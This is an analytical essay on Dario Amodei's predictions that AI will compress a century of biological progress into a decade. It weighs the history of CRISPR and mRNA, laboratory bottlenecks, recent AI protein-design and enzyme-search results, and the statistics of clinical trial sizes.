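# Biology and physical health predictions in Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

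## October 2024: the argument for a century of biology in ten years

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes what the world might look like if very capable AI arrives and everything goes right. In the first part, on biology and physical health, he predicts that AI will let medicine make in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He expects this progress to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, end most cancer, prevent or cure most genetic disease, prevent Alzheimer's, improve treatment of most other ailments, give people control over their weight, appearance and reproduction, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years.

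Amodei calls the essay's contents guesses, writes that his list of predictions "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details", and hopes that a group of experts will write a better version. The essay has still had influence. Jonah Cool, Anthropic's head of life sciences partnerships, named it as an inspiration in Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), and at least one economist has built a formal model around a phrase from it. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject, and he acknowledges that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk up the benefits of AI.

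Amodei has worked in biology himself. According to *Dario Amodei*, the Hertz Foundation's profile of its former fellow, he earned a physics doctorate at Princeton, where he studied neural circuits and developed new devices for recording from nerve cells. He then worked at Stanford's medical school on mass spectrometry, which identifies proteins by the masses of their fragments, and on the search for markers of cancer. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he recalled starting to despair that biology was "too complicated for humans to understand", and seeing early neural networks as a possible way out. By his own account, then, he had the idea that biology is short of intelligence before Anthropic existed.

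### Powerful AI and the virtual biologist

The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including video, a keyboard and the internet. It can take on a task lasting days or weeks and finish it alone, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. It runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and gives the same definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

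In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or could take much longer. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% confident of having it within ten years, as cpwalker reports in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*. The deadline for the medical forecast depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it had arrived in 2026, the deadline would fall between 2031 and 2036, and each year of delay makes it a year later.

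Amodei's reply to sceptical biologists also depends on the definition. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have been bringing their methods into biology for thirty years, with real successes but without the transformation people had hoped for. Sceptics often complain that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more data or cleaner data. Amodei answers that they are picturing AI as a tool for data analysis, which he says is the most common misconception he meets. He means a virtual biologist that does the whole job, which includes choosing experiments, running them through robots or by instructing people (much as a senior scientist instructs graduate students), interpreting the results and inventing new ways of measuring things. The reply is a good one if the system can do all of that, but the complaint would still apply to an AI that was brilliant at analysis and mediocre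 at picking the next experiment.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei borrows a way of thinking from economics to consider how much a million virtual biologists would speed up biology. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots helps very little once it has run out of planes. He similarly asks how much faster a task gets done when more intelligence is applied and everything else stays the same. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence and lists five things that can limit it.

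- Speed of the outside world: cells and animals run at their own pace, and experiments often have to come one after another.
- Need for data: particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: in a chaotic system, even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly.
- Constraints from humans: these include laws, clinical trial requirements and people's reluctance to change their habits.
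- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light.

He thinks the first three limits matter most in biology and are closely linked. Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and studies in people years or even decades. These experiments produce plenty of data, but the data are ambiguous. He says his own protein measurements often didn't show which type of cell a protein had come from, or which part of the cell. Human constraints come in later, with clinical trials.

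He expects these limits to loosen over time, because intelligence can be used to get around them, for example by finding a test in a dish that replaces an animal test. But he does not expect them to vanish, unlike people who foresee near-instant transformation. In a later interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, excerpted in the LessWrong page *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that a "Machine God" would do much better at such problems than 100 million geniuses, because at some point "you just have to try things". *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) makes a similar but harsher point, that a laboratory could use millions of hours of AI work and make little progress if its experiments and its review of results can't keep up.

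### From one discovery a year to a tenfold speed-up

Despite these limits, Amodei thinks intelligence would still speed biology up a great deal. He bases this on a small class of discoveries, most of them tools for measuring living things or intervening in them. His examples include microscopy, genome sequencing, the germ theory of disease, CRISPR, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to cut and edit DNA at a chosen spot. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for a piece of a virus, so that the body's own cells make the piece and the immune system learns to recognise it. In CAR-T therapy, doctors take immune cells from a patient, engineer them to attack a cancer and put them back.

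The argument then runs as follows.

1. Roughly one such discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, because each one cuts through the complexity and the shortage of good data.
2. Talent sets the pace of these discoveries. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which looks more like skill than like luck in a long search. Many could have come years earlier. Many began as scrappy or neglected projects, which suggests that ingenuity counted for more than money.
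3. Most of them don't depend on one another, so scientists could pursue many at once. Amodei thinks hundreds are waiting.
4. Powerful AI would supply far more talent and could raise the rate at least tenfold. Since the rest of biology and medicine "mostly follows" from these discoveries, 5 to 10 years would then yield 50 to 100 years of progress.

Amodei offers AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning AI system that predicts protein shapes, as a proof of principle, though he concedes that it is a narrow tool.

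The argument has a gap between its first step and its last. If big discoveries account for only half of progress, and the follow-up work that makes up the other half continues at its old pace, then a tenfold rise in discoveries makes overall progress 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would bring 55 years of progress, which just reaches the bottom of the predicted range, and five years would bring about 27. A full tenfold speedup requires the follow-up work to accelerate too. For a drug, that work includes three phases of human trials. Phase I tests safety and dose, Phase II looks for early signs of benefit, and Phase III is a large study meant to support approval. Amodei thinks trials would go much faster for drugs that work very well.

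Amodei treats the upper limit on progress as a minimum delay rather than a cap on the rate. This is why he is "very skeptical" that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, yet open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10, an idea he admits may sound absurd. Both would require a speed-up of at least a hundredfold. But a line of research that needs four successive rounds of animal experiments at six months each will take two years, whether the world is pursuing ten such lines or ten thousand. None of them could finish in one year, while an enormous number could finish side by side in ten. How many could do so depends on serial dependence, meaning how often one discovery must be finished before the next can begin. Amodei's claim that "many, perhaps most" of the discoveries are free of this dependence rests on his general experience as a biologist.

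### Was intelligence the scarce input?

The second step of the argument carries most of the weight, and the history behind it is messier than the essay suggests.

Amodei's main example of a discovery that came late is CRISPR, which he describes as a part of the bacterial immune system "known since the 1980s" that people took another 25 years to repurpose. In the 1980s, however, scientists knew it only as a strange repeated sequence. Yoshizumi Ishino found the sequence in 1987 while studying an unrelated gene, and Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre (2018) write in *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence* that it was then "hardly possible" to predict its function. It matched nothing in the databases, and reading that stretch of DNA precisely took several months, compared with a day now. The short segments between the repeats match the DNA of viruses that attack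 bacteria, which revealed what CRISPR does, but nobody could see the match until enough genomes were available for comparison. Another review, *CRISPR/Cas-Mediated Genome Engineering in Plants*, gives the same reason for the delay.

The early genomes even misled researchers into suspecting that CRISPR helped organisms cope with high temperatures, because most of the first genomes from archaea, a group of microbes in which CRISPR is especially common, came from species that live in extreme heat. Three groups independently published the correct explanation in 2005, which is what one would expect if a shortage of data had held researchers back until shortly before then.

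The years after 2005 support Amodei's argument better. Ishino and colleagues call the 2005 papers "grossly underappreciated". Experiments proved CRISPR's immune function in 2007, and researchers used it to edit human cells some years later. Someone who had read the whole literature and seen what mattered might have saved much of this time. So perhaps seven of the 25 years seem to have been lost to a shortage of insight, and most of the rest to a shortage of DNA sequences. Amodei could fairly reply that genome sequencing is also on his list, and that more talent would have brought it forward too. But that would make CRISPR an example of serial dependence, because it had to wait for sequencing.

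The history of mRNA vaccines raises a different doubt, about money. In *Progress Deferred*, a paper for the think tank Institute for Progress, Tim Hwang asks why these vaccines did not exist before 2020, even though a researcher had proposed using mRNA as a drug in 1988. His main answer is a lack of resources. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found out how to get modified mRNA into cells without provoking an immune reaction, and published the work in 2005. Funders turned down their grant proposals, leading journals rejected the paper as an incremental improvement, and drug companies saw vaccines as a poor business. During the pandemic, Operation Warp Speed, an $18 billion American programme, backed several kinds of vaccine, and researchers solved the remaining practical problems within months.

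Amodei cites the neglect of mRNA as evidence for his argument, and it partly supports him, since wiser funders would have backed Karikó. But more brilliant scientists would have met the same refusals from funders. Cheap AI researchers would lower the cost of scientific thinking, but they would do much less to lower the cost of factories and large trials, where much of the pandemic money went.

Other accounts give more weight to the science. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* attributes the thirty-year wait to unsolved technical problems, including the immune reaction and the need to optimise several parts of the mRNA molecule so that it would last and cells would read it well. This explanation fits Amodei's argument better, because a virtual biologist is meant to solve technical problems. The two accounts are compatible, since the problems were real and few people were working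 on them because there was little money. It is hard to say from the outside how much better minds alone would have sped up the work.

Karikó's summary also complicates the claim that a handful of people make the big discoveries. In *Abstracts of the 14th C1-inhibitor Deficiency and Angioedema Workshop* (2025), she credits "hundreds of scientists" over sixty years. By 1978 researchers could put isolated mRNA into mammalian cells and get the protein it encoded. A method from 1984 let them make mRNA for any protein, and her own work on the immune reaction came later. Prizes and popular histories credit only a few people at the end of such a sequence. When the same people do succeed repeatedly, skill is only one explanation, because early success also brings better equipment, better students and easier funding.

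Hindsight also skews the evidence, because people remember the neglected projects that turned out to matter and have mostly forgotten the ones that deserved neglect. Hwang judges that the low opinion of mRNA was mistaken but "arguably a reasonable evaluation" given what was known at the time. Related approaches had failed badly. In 2007, Merck's experimental HIV vaccine, which used a virus to carry DNA into cells, was found to give no protection and may have made infection more likely in some recipients. A much more intelligent observer in 2007 might have known from the chemistry that mRNA would do better, but if the only way to find out was to run the trials, a lack of intelligence was not the obstacle.

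### Where a factor of ten could come from

This history makes it plausible that more intelligence would have sped up progress, but it doesn't show by how much. Amodei presents his tenfold figure as a guess. Others have tried to derive a figure.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing by which the part of a job that can't be accelerated limits the speed-up of the whole. If 90% of research is routine work that AI can make almost instantaneous, and 10% is a chain of insights that has to proceed step by step, research can go at most ten times faster. This matches Amodei's figure, but the 90% is an assumption, and the reasoning is nearly the reverse of his. He expects AI to produce the insights and experiments to cause the delay, whereas in the paper experiments are the part that speeds up.

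Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats the question more generally in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He models research as a large set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, under a fixed budget. The rate of progress depends on three quantities: the share of tasks that machines can do (γ), how good they are at those tasks, and how badly a weak task holds back the others (θ, a negative number that is more negative when bottlenecks are tighter). In this model, the marginal return to intelligence equals the machines' share of the research budget, so a 1% improvement in the machines never raises the rate of progress by more than 1%. The return shrinks as the machines improve, because spending shifts to the tasks that still need people.

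Jones's growth equation also implies a ceiling on the speedup. Even if machines became infinitely good at their share of the tasks, research would be only (1 − γ)^(1/θ − 1) times as fast as all-human research. With 90% of tasks automated, that factor is 10 under the tightest possible bottlenecks and 100 at the milder setting of θ = −1. With half the tasks automated, the factors are 2 and 4. For bottlenecks in this range, the tenfold guess is therefore achievable if AI can take over nine tenths of biological research, but not if it can take over only half.

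Even this may be too optimistic about biology. In Jones's baseline model, the remaining human tasks speed up because money saved elsewhere is spent on them, but more money can't speed up an experiment that has to wait for mice to age. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar assumption, and separately concludes that a century of technological progress across all fields in a decade is more likely than not. Its simple model requires about a 1,000-fold increase in AI research effort. It raises this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which assumes that extra thinking can make up for time spent waiting.

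Whether AI can speed up biology this much depends on laboratory work. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimate that future AI could speed up cognitive research tasks by up to 100 times and physical ones by up to 25 times. But the eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted were sceptical of any such acceleration in designing and running experiments.

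## Late 2024 to 2026: slow experiments, and what AI has done in the laboratory

Biologists raised doubts about the pace of experiments within weeks of Amodei's essay. Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, which publishes essays on biology, responded in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024). He called the vision inspiring and agreed with Amodei about what holds biology back, but thought Amodei had said too little about the tools that would fix it. He argued that many of the obstacles are physical rather than computational, and that scientists will have to overcome many of them in the laboratory before AI can do what Amodei wants.

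### Why experiments take so long

Nearly every experiment in molecular biology needs DNA cloning, the copying of a stretch of DNA and its insertion into living cells. Cloning takes up to a week, because each step lasts between a few hours and a day. Scientists usually grow the DNA inside the bacterium *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes at best. Human cells divide more slowly, about once a day, while Alzheimer's disease develops over decades and ageing over a lifetime.

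To shorten these delays, McCarty suggests shrinking the *E. coli* genome, breeding faster strains, or switching to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes. He estimates that bacteria growing twice as fast, or a way of cloning without living cells, would save a day or two per experiment. For a week's work, that is a speed-up of perhaps 1.2 to 1.4 times, which is useful but far short of tenfold. Amodei answers that intelligence can find new methods that skip the slow steps, and McCarty doesn't really disagree. He thinks people could solve these problems without AI, but would probably solve them sooner with it.

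Cost also limits how many ideas a laboratory can try. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per base (one letter of the sequence) in 2000 to about $0.10, then stopped falling around 2020. The DNA for a protein of 1,000 amino acids now costs about $300. McCarty thinks another hundredfold drop would be one of the best ways to speed up experiments. Amodei would reply that a smarter scientist chooses better experiments and so needs fewer of them. That seems right, but his other answer, running many lines of work in parallel, makes the cost problem worse, because a million virtual biologists each testing a protein would still need to buy the DNA.

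The complexity of cells is harder to overcome. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. When scientists deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest appeared normal. McCarty hopes for a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments, which would be a very powerful example of the new methods Amodei has in mind. But building one requires much better measurements of how cells change over time, and those have to come from experiments. McCarty compares this to the chicken and the egg. The speed-up could still come, but after a slower period of collecting data, which will use up some of the 5 to 10 years unless scientists finish it before powerful AI arrives.

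McCarty also doubts that robots will take over laboratory work soon. He quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months working out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket. A robot would have had to detect an oily film that nobody had told it to look for. Amodei's virtual biologist could instruct people instead, but the experiments would then go only as fast as people could do them.

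Other early responses focused more on scientific thinking than on lab work. One predicted that AI would plan experiments better than any person and that molecular design was especially ready to speed up. Another, from the stem-cell field, described Amodei's hopes for regrowing tissue as fairly plausible but expressed uncertainty about whether AI could have the original ideas that a lab head needs.

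### What waiting does to a tenfold speed-up

To see how much the waiting matters, suppose a ten-year project involves four years of thinking, planning and analysis, and six years of waiting for experiments that each last a year and have to happen one after another.

| What changes | Years needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 |
| Thinking becomes instant | 6 | 1.7 |
| Better choices also halve the number of experiments | 3 | 3.3 |
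| New methods also cut each experiment to four months | 1 | 10 |

Even infinitely fast thinking gives only a 1.7-fold gain. For a tenfold gain, the waiting must fall from six years to one, which in this example takes both better-chosen experiments and faster methods. Parallel work can help within the project if some of the experiments don't depend on each other. For instance, running them in three pairs would cut the six years to three.

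Running ten such projects at the same time would support Amodei's prediction, which is about the progress of a whole field, but it wouldn't help someone waiting for one particular treatment.

### Claude's protein designs

By 2026, AI developers had published laboratory tests showing which parts of this process their systems can speed up. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes two of these tests, both using the company's Claude models.

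The larger one was about binders, proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. Many medicines work by attaching to something in the body, and a specialist has typically needed weeks or months to design a binder for one target. Anthropic asked two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, for 30 binders per target. The models chose where on each target the binders should attach, generated candidates with specialist design programs already used in the field, refined them on the computer and picked the ones worth making. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins.

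Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, and the models succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. When each model handled all its targets in a single 48-hour session, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs and 22.6% of Opus 4.8's bound. When Mythos Preview worked on each target in a separate 24-hour session, 35.1% of its designs bound. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10 to 15%. In an earlier public design competition for one of the targets, RBX1, 3.7% of entries bound. In Mythos Preview's single-target sessions, 40% of its RBX1 designs bound, and its top-ranked design beat the competition's winning entry. None of 90 designs for maltose-binding protein was confirmed to bind, as the protein's smooth surface gives a binder little to hold on to. Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, an inflammation protein that several expert groups had struggled with, but the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic doesn't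 know why.

The comparison with the usual rate is rough, because that rate pools many earlier campaigns with different mixes of targets. Anthropic also did not run a human team with the same large amount of computing. Each 48-hour session could use up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously. The single-target sessions had nearly three times as much computing time per target, which may explain part of the gain from working on one target at a time.

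Still, this is decent evidence for Amodei's point about better-chosen experiments. To get one protein that binds, a laboratory has to make about eight at a hit rate of 12.5%, but only about three at 35%. That saves money and materials, and also time if the laboratory can skip a second round. It doesn't make each round shorter. Claude finished work in a day or two that can take a person weeks, but the laboratory tests still took weeks.

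Anthropic's staff gave no scientific guidance once the sessions had started, but they had already made some of the important decisions. They chose the targets, mostly well-studied ones, and supplied a collection of papers and a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, or perhaps 20,000 words. A virtual biologist would have to choose its own targets. The reported tests measured only whether the proteins attached to their targets and how tightly, not whether they blocked the targets' activity or did anything useful in a cell. Anthropic calls a tight binder just the first step towards a drug, and notes that small binders like these are not a standard type of medicine.

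For the second test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's routine check of one chemical sample. Claude had to work out how many hydrogen atoms produced each peak in the data and how pure the sample was. It finished the two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes, and measured the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. It also proposed a follow-up test with heavy water to check four doubtful peaks, which the laboratory had independently run. Claude first wrongly reported that all four peaks had vanished in the follow-up, when only two had, but it caught the mistake itself.

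The laboratory took four days to finish its report. According to its records, each hydrogen spectrum took only about two minutes of hands-on processing, and the purity results were ready about two hours after the sample went into the machine. Most of the four days seems to have been spent waiting for busy people to get to the work. AI could plausibly remove that kind of delay, and there may be a lot of it in biology, but one routine sample isn't enough to estimate how much.

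Both tests used Claude Science, Anthropic's application for researchers. One scientist who tried it in June 2026 gave it a data project that had sat untouched for over a year. The application ran unattended for a couple of hours and made some mistakes on its first attempt, but the scientist still considered it a major advance. Access is also limited. In August 2026 Anthropic was blocking protein design in its most capable general model because the same skills could help someone make a biological weapon. It was still preparing an access programme for scientists.

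### The ART enzyme system

People had picked the targets for the binder test. In September 2026 Anthropic reported work closer to exploration in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). This was the first announced result from the biology laboratory the company had opened that year.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explain why they thought AI could help. DNA databases now hold billions of protein sequences. Ordinary search programs sort these by features specified in advance, so they miss unexpected features. An expert reading the DNA can spot those, but no group of experts can read billions of sequences. This makes the search one of biology's clearest cases of progress limited by scarce intelligence.

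In one brief, the team asked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 then searched 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for 21.5 hours without human input. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search took 949 agent sessions, in which one agent carried out each task and a second reviewed it. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

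One report described a system in viruses that infect bacteria. An AI agent reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern "by eye", counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The system consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and an array of 3 to 21 repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. The team named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, but it lacks the genes that normally sit beside a CRISPR array.

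Human scientists did the laboratory work and found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the repeats probably have a function. But the team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system is for.

Amodei called it a "Claude-led discovery", and biologists objected to both "Claude-led" and "discovery". Some said it was too early to call it a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a post, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, in which one biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that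 Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota made a similar point in October, noting that the results don't demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, was more positive, calling the work "genuinely intriguing".

The other objection was that Claude had not really led the work. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his unpublished doctoral research had already described the same pattern. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account, and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from them. Anthropic denies this, and Mestre says he can't prove it and isn't alleging deliberate copying. He thinks the search more likely involved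 more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Outsiders can't settle the question while his work is unpublished. If he is right about the pattern, Claude's find would be less original, but an AI system would still have picked out, in less than a day, something an expert also thought worth studying.

Scientists took twenty years to get from first seeing the CRISPR repeats to proving what they do. ART is near the start of that process, though with far more DNA available for comparison. The agents did the part that requires no waiting, since the sequences were already in a database. If AI also helped to find out within a year or two what ART does, that would be much stronger evidence for Amodei's argument than the search.

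### Robin and the choice of the next experiment

Amodei's virtual biologist also has to use the result of one experiment to choose the next. Claude did this in a small way when it proposed the heavy-water check. Robin, a system that Ali Essam Ghareeb and colleagues built at FutureHouse, went further. The paper on Robin was one of two about AI agents that *Nature* published on 19 May 2026. *Artificial intelligence agents get ready to take on the scientific method* (Moran, 2026) presented both papers as real-world demonstrations of what such agents could do to biomedical research.

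Robin combines agents that search the scientific literature with another, Finch, that analyses laboratory data. The team applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested looking for drugs that help a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris, and proposed candidates, which people tested on cells in dishes. Finch analysed the results, and Robin used the analysis to propose further experiments, including one to measure which genes a promising drug had switched on. The process led to ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug that nobody had previously proposed for this disease.

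Of these results, Robin's covers the most of the virtual biologist's job, from forming a hypothesis to choosing experiments, interpreting them and choosing the next ones. People still picked the disease and did the bench work, much as Rodriques had expected when he wrote about the leaking gasket. Better choices of hypotheses and experiments could reduce the number of rounds a project needs, but the paper doesn't measure how many rounds a good human team would have taken, so the size of any saving is unknown. Choosing a drug that doctors already prescribe also avoids much of the early work on safety. But the evidence for ripasudil against macular degeneration comes from cells, and only a trial in patients can show whether it protects sight.

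## 2024 to 2026: whether better drugs would shorten clinical trials

A result in cells, like Robin's for ripasudil, is still years away from being a medicine. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European regulatory system. Most candidates never get through. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), gives a success rate of about 10% for drugs entering trials, and only 57.8% for those that reach Phase III. At 7 to 8 years per candidate, testing and approving a drug that powerful AI designed on its first day would take most of Amodei's 5 to 10 years, leaving no time for a second attempt.

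Amodei's 2024 essay argues that more effective drugs would get through trials faster. He agrees that bureaucracy slows trials down, but he attributes much of the delay to the need for rigorous tests of drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell the benefit from chance. A drug that works very well needs a smaller study and can qualify for accelerated approval. He thinks such a drug could take about a year from end to end. If companies test many drugs at once, and each disease needs only "a few tries", the whole process would fit comfortably into a decade.

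### How much smaller a trial can get

A standard rule of thumb in statistics supports the first step of this argument. When a trial compares a drug with a placebo on some measurement, such as blood pressure, the number of patients needed in each arm (each group) is roughly

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. The 16 comes from the convention that a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the drug does nothing.

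A trial of a weak drug, with an effect size of 0.2, needs about 400 patients per arm, while a trial of a strong one, at 0.8, needs 25. A drug four times as strong therefore needs a trial one-sixteenth the size. Smaller trials also let researchers test more drugs at once, because 20,000 volunteers could fill 25 trials of 800 people or 400 trials of 50.

The saving in time is smaller. If the clinics in each trial recruit a total of 20 patients a month and follow each one for a year, the trial of the weak drug takes 52 months and the trial of the strong drug takes 14.5, which is 3.6 times as fast. The year of follow-up makes up most of those 14.5 months.

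Small trials also reveal little about safety. If a side effect occurs in one person in 1,000, researchers have to give the drug to about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. With 25 people, the chance is about 2.5%. Regulators could reasonably accept that uncertainty for a drug that cures a fatal disease, but it would be much harder to accept for one that healthy people take for decades, as preventing Alzheimer's might require.

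### The COVID vaccines

Amodei's example of a strong product moving fast is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which by his count took nine months to win approval and "arguably should have" taken about two. The review *mRNA COVID-19 vaccines* gives their effectiveness against symptomatic disease as more than 94%. Their trials still had to be very large, because only a small share of any group catches a given disease within a few months. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people and Moderna about 30,000. By the final analysis of the Pfizer trial, 170 participants had fallen ill, 162 of them in the placebo group. That was far more than enough cases to prove that the vaccine worked, but the company needed tens of thousands of volunteers to collect them quickly.

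The review instead attributes the speed to companies overlapping the phases of their trials and manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Both were expensive risks, and governments covered much of the cost. Nobody knew how effective the vaccines were until November 2020, so their effectiveness can only explain why the United States granted an emergency authorisation within about a month of that.

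Finishing in two months would probably have required a different kind of trial, such as a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. The two doses were three or four weeks apart, which would have left only about a month to measure protection. Joshua Morrison's organisation, 1Day Sooner, represents people willing to take part in challenge trials. In Complex Systems' *The future of pandemic preparedness, with Joshua Morrison*, he says that scientific readiness, ethical debates and timing all kept these trials from happening before the vaccines had been shown to work. The vaccines are therefore better evidence of what money and flexible procedures can do than of Amodei's claim about strong drugs.

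### Teslo's reply: success and speed

The subject came up again in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel said that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei said he had made the same point in his essay, and that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then asked him to suppose that trials took a year.

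Teslo, who co-founded a project that campaigns for more and faster clinical trials, wrote her article in reply to this exchange. She attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, but in the transcript Patel supposes it. The error matters little because Amodei's essay gives the same figure.

Teslo's main objection is that the argument conflates a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better-designed drug is more likely to succeed, but the company still has to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and ship temperature-sensitive vials to hospitals, and the drug's effects and side effects still take time to appear. The company's confidence in the drug doesn't speed up any of these steps. Teslo acknowledges that researchers sometimes stop a trial early because the benefit is overwhelming, but she doesn't see this as a general solution.

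She also doubts that AI could make drugs so reliable that trials become a formality, at least without many more trials first. Large Phase III trials mostly confirm whether a drug works, while researchers learn from small early trials how it behaves in the human body and how the disease responds. Most AI systems for drug development learn from cells and animals, which don't perfectly predict how people respond, so near-certain predictions would need far more human data from early trials. Amodei hopes that AI will produce better animal and cell models, or even simulations, and so reduce the number of attempts in people. Developing these would involve the same chicken-and-egg problem as McCarty's virtual cell.

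### The osteoporosis case

Teslo's best evidence concerns osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, because rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone and respond to drugs much as women do. Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with the 57.8% average. If a high chance of success were enough to attract companies, many should be developing drugs for such a common disease, yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

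Teslo blames the cost of the trials. Fractures, the outcome that matters, are infrequent even among people at high risk, and they depend on many things besides bone strength, such as how often people fall. So a Phase III trial typically has to enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

This is a convincing case against the idea that reliable drugs automatically get fast trials. But Amodei's argument depends on drugs having large effects, and a drug that is almost certain to work may still have only a modest effect, in which case it needs an enormous trial.

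A second rule of thumb is that a trial counting events such as fractures needs to observe about 31 / (ln r)² of them, where r is the event rate on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical trial with two equal arms, in which 1% of the comparison group have a fracture each year.

| Reduction in fractures | Fractures the trial must observe | People followed for three years |
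|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 250 | about 9,700 |
| 50% | about 65 | about 2,900 |
| 80% | about 12 | about 700 |

The first row is close to the trials Teslo describes. The last row is a much more manageable study, which a company could finish in about a year if it enrolled 2,000 people. So Amodei's argument holds even for osteoporosis if the drug is strong enough. But it's doubtful that such a drug could exist, because a bone drug can't stop people from falling, and a new one has to beat the treatments patients already take.

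The other way to shorten such a trial is to measure something that changes sooner. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome patients care about, such as bone density in place of fractures. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density for this purpose. In her account, the obstacles were institutional rather than scientific. Different companies held the trial data, nobody had much incentive to pay for an endpoint that all their competitors could use, and the regulatory process was long and opaque. AI could help find new surrogates, but getting them accepted would involve the same problems.

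Surrogates also affect which diseases attract money. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research. In blood cancers, 92% of drug approvals used short-term surrogates, compared with about half in solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%. If AI makes drug design cheap but trials stay slow, the result may therefore be many new cancer drugs but few for chronic diseases or ageing.

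### What AI could do once a drug exists

Abhishaike Mahajan, who works at the cancer company Noetik, also thinks that the problem in drug development is testing ideas rather than finding them. In his interview *AI After Drug Development*, he says that drug developers rarely lack interesting ideas at the start, and that testing each one is enormously expensive. But he sees this as a reason to apply AI to the trials themselves.

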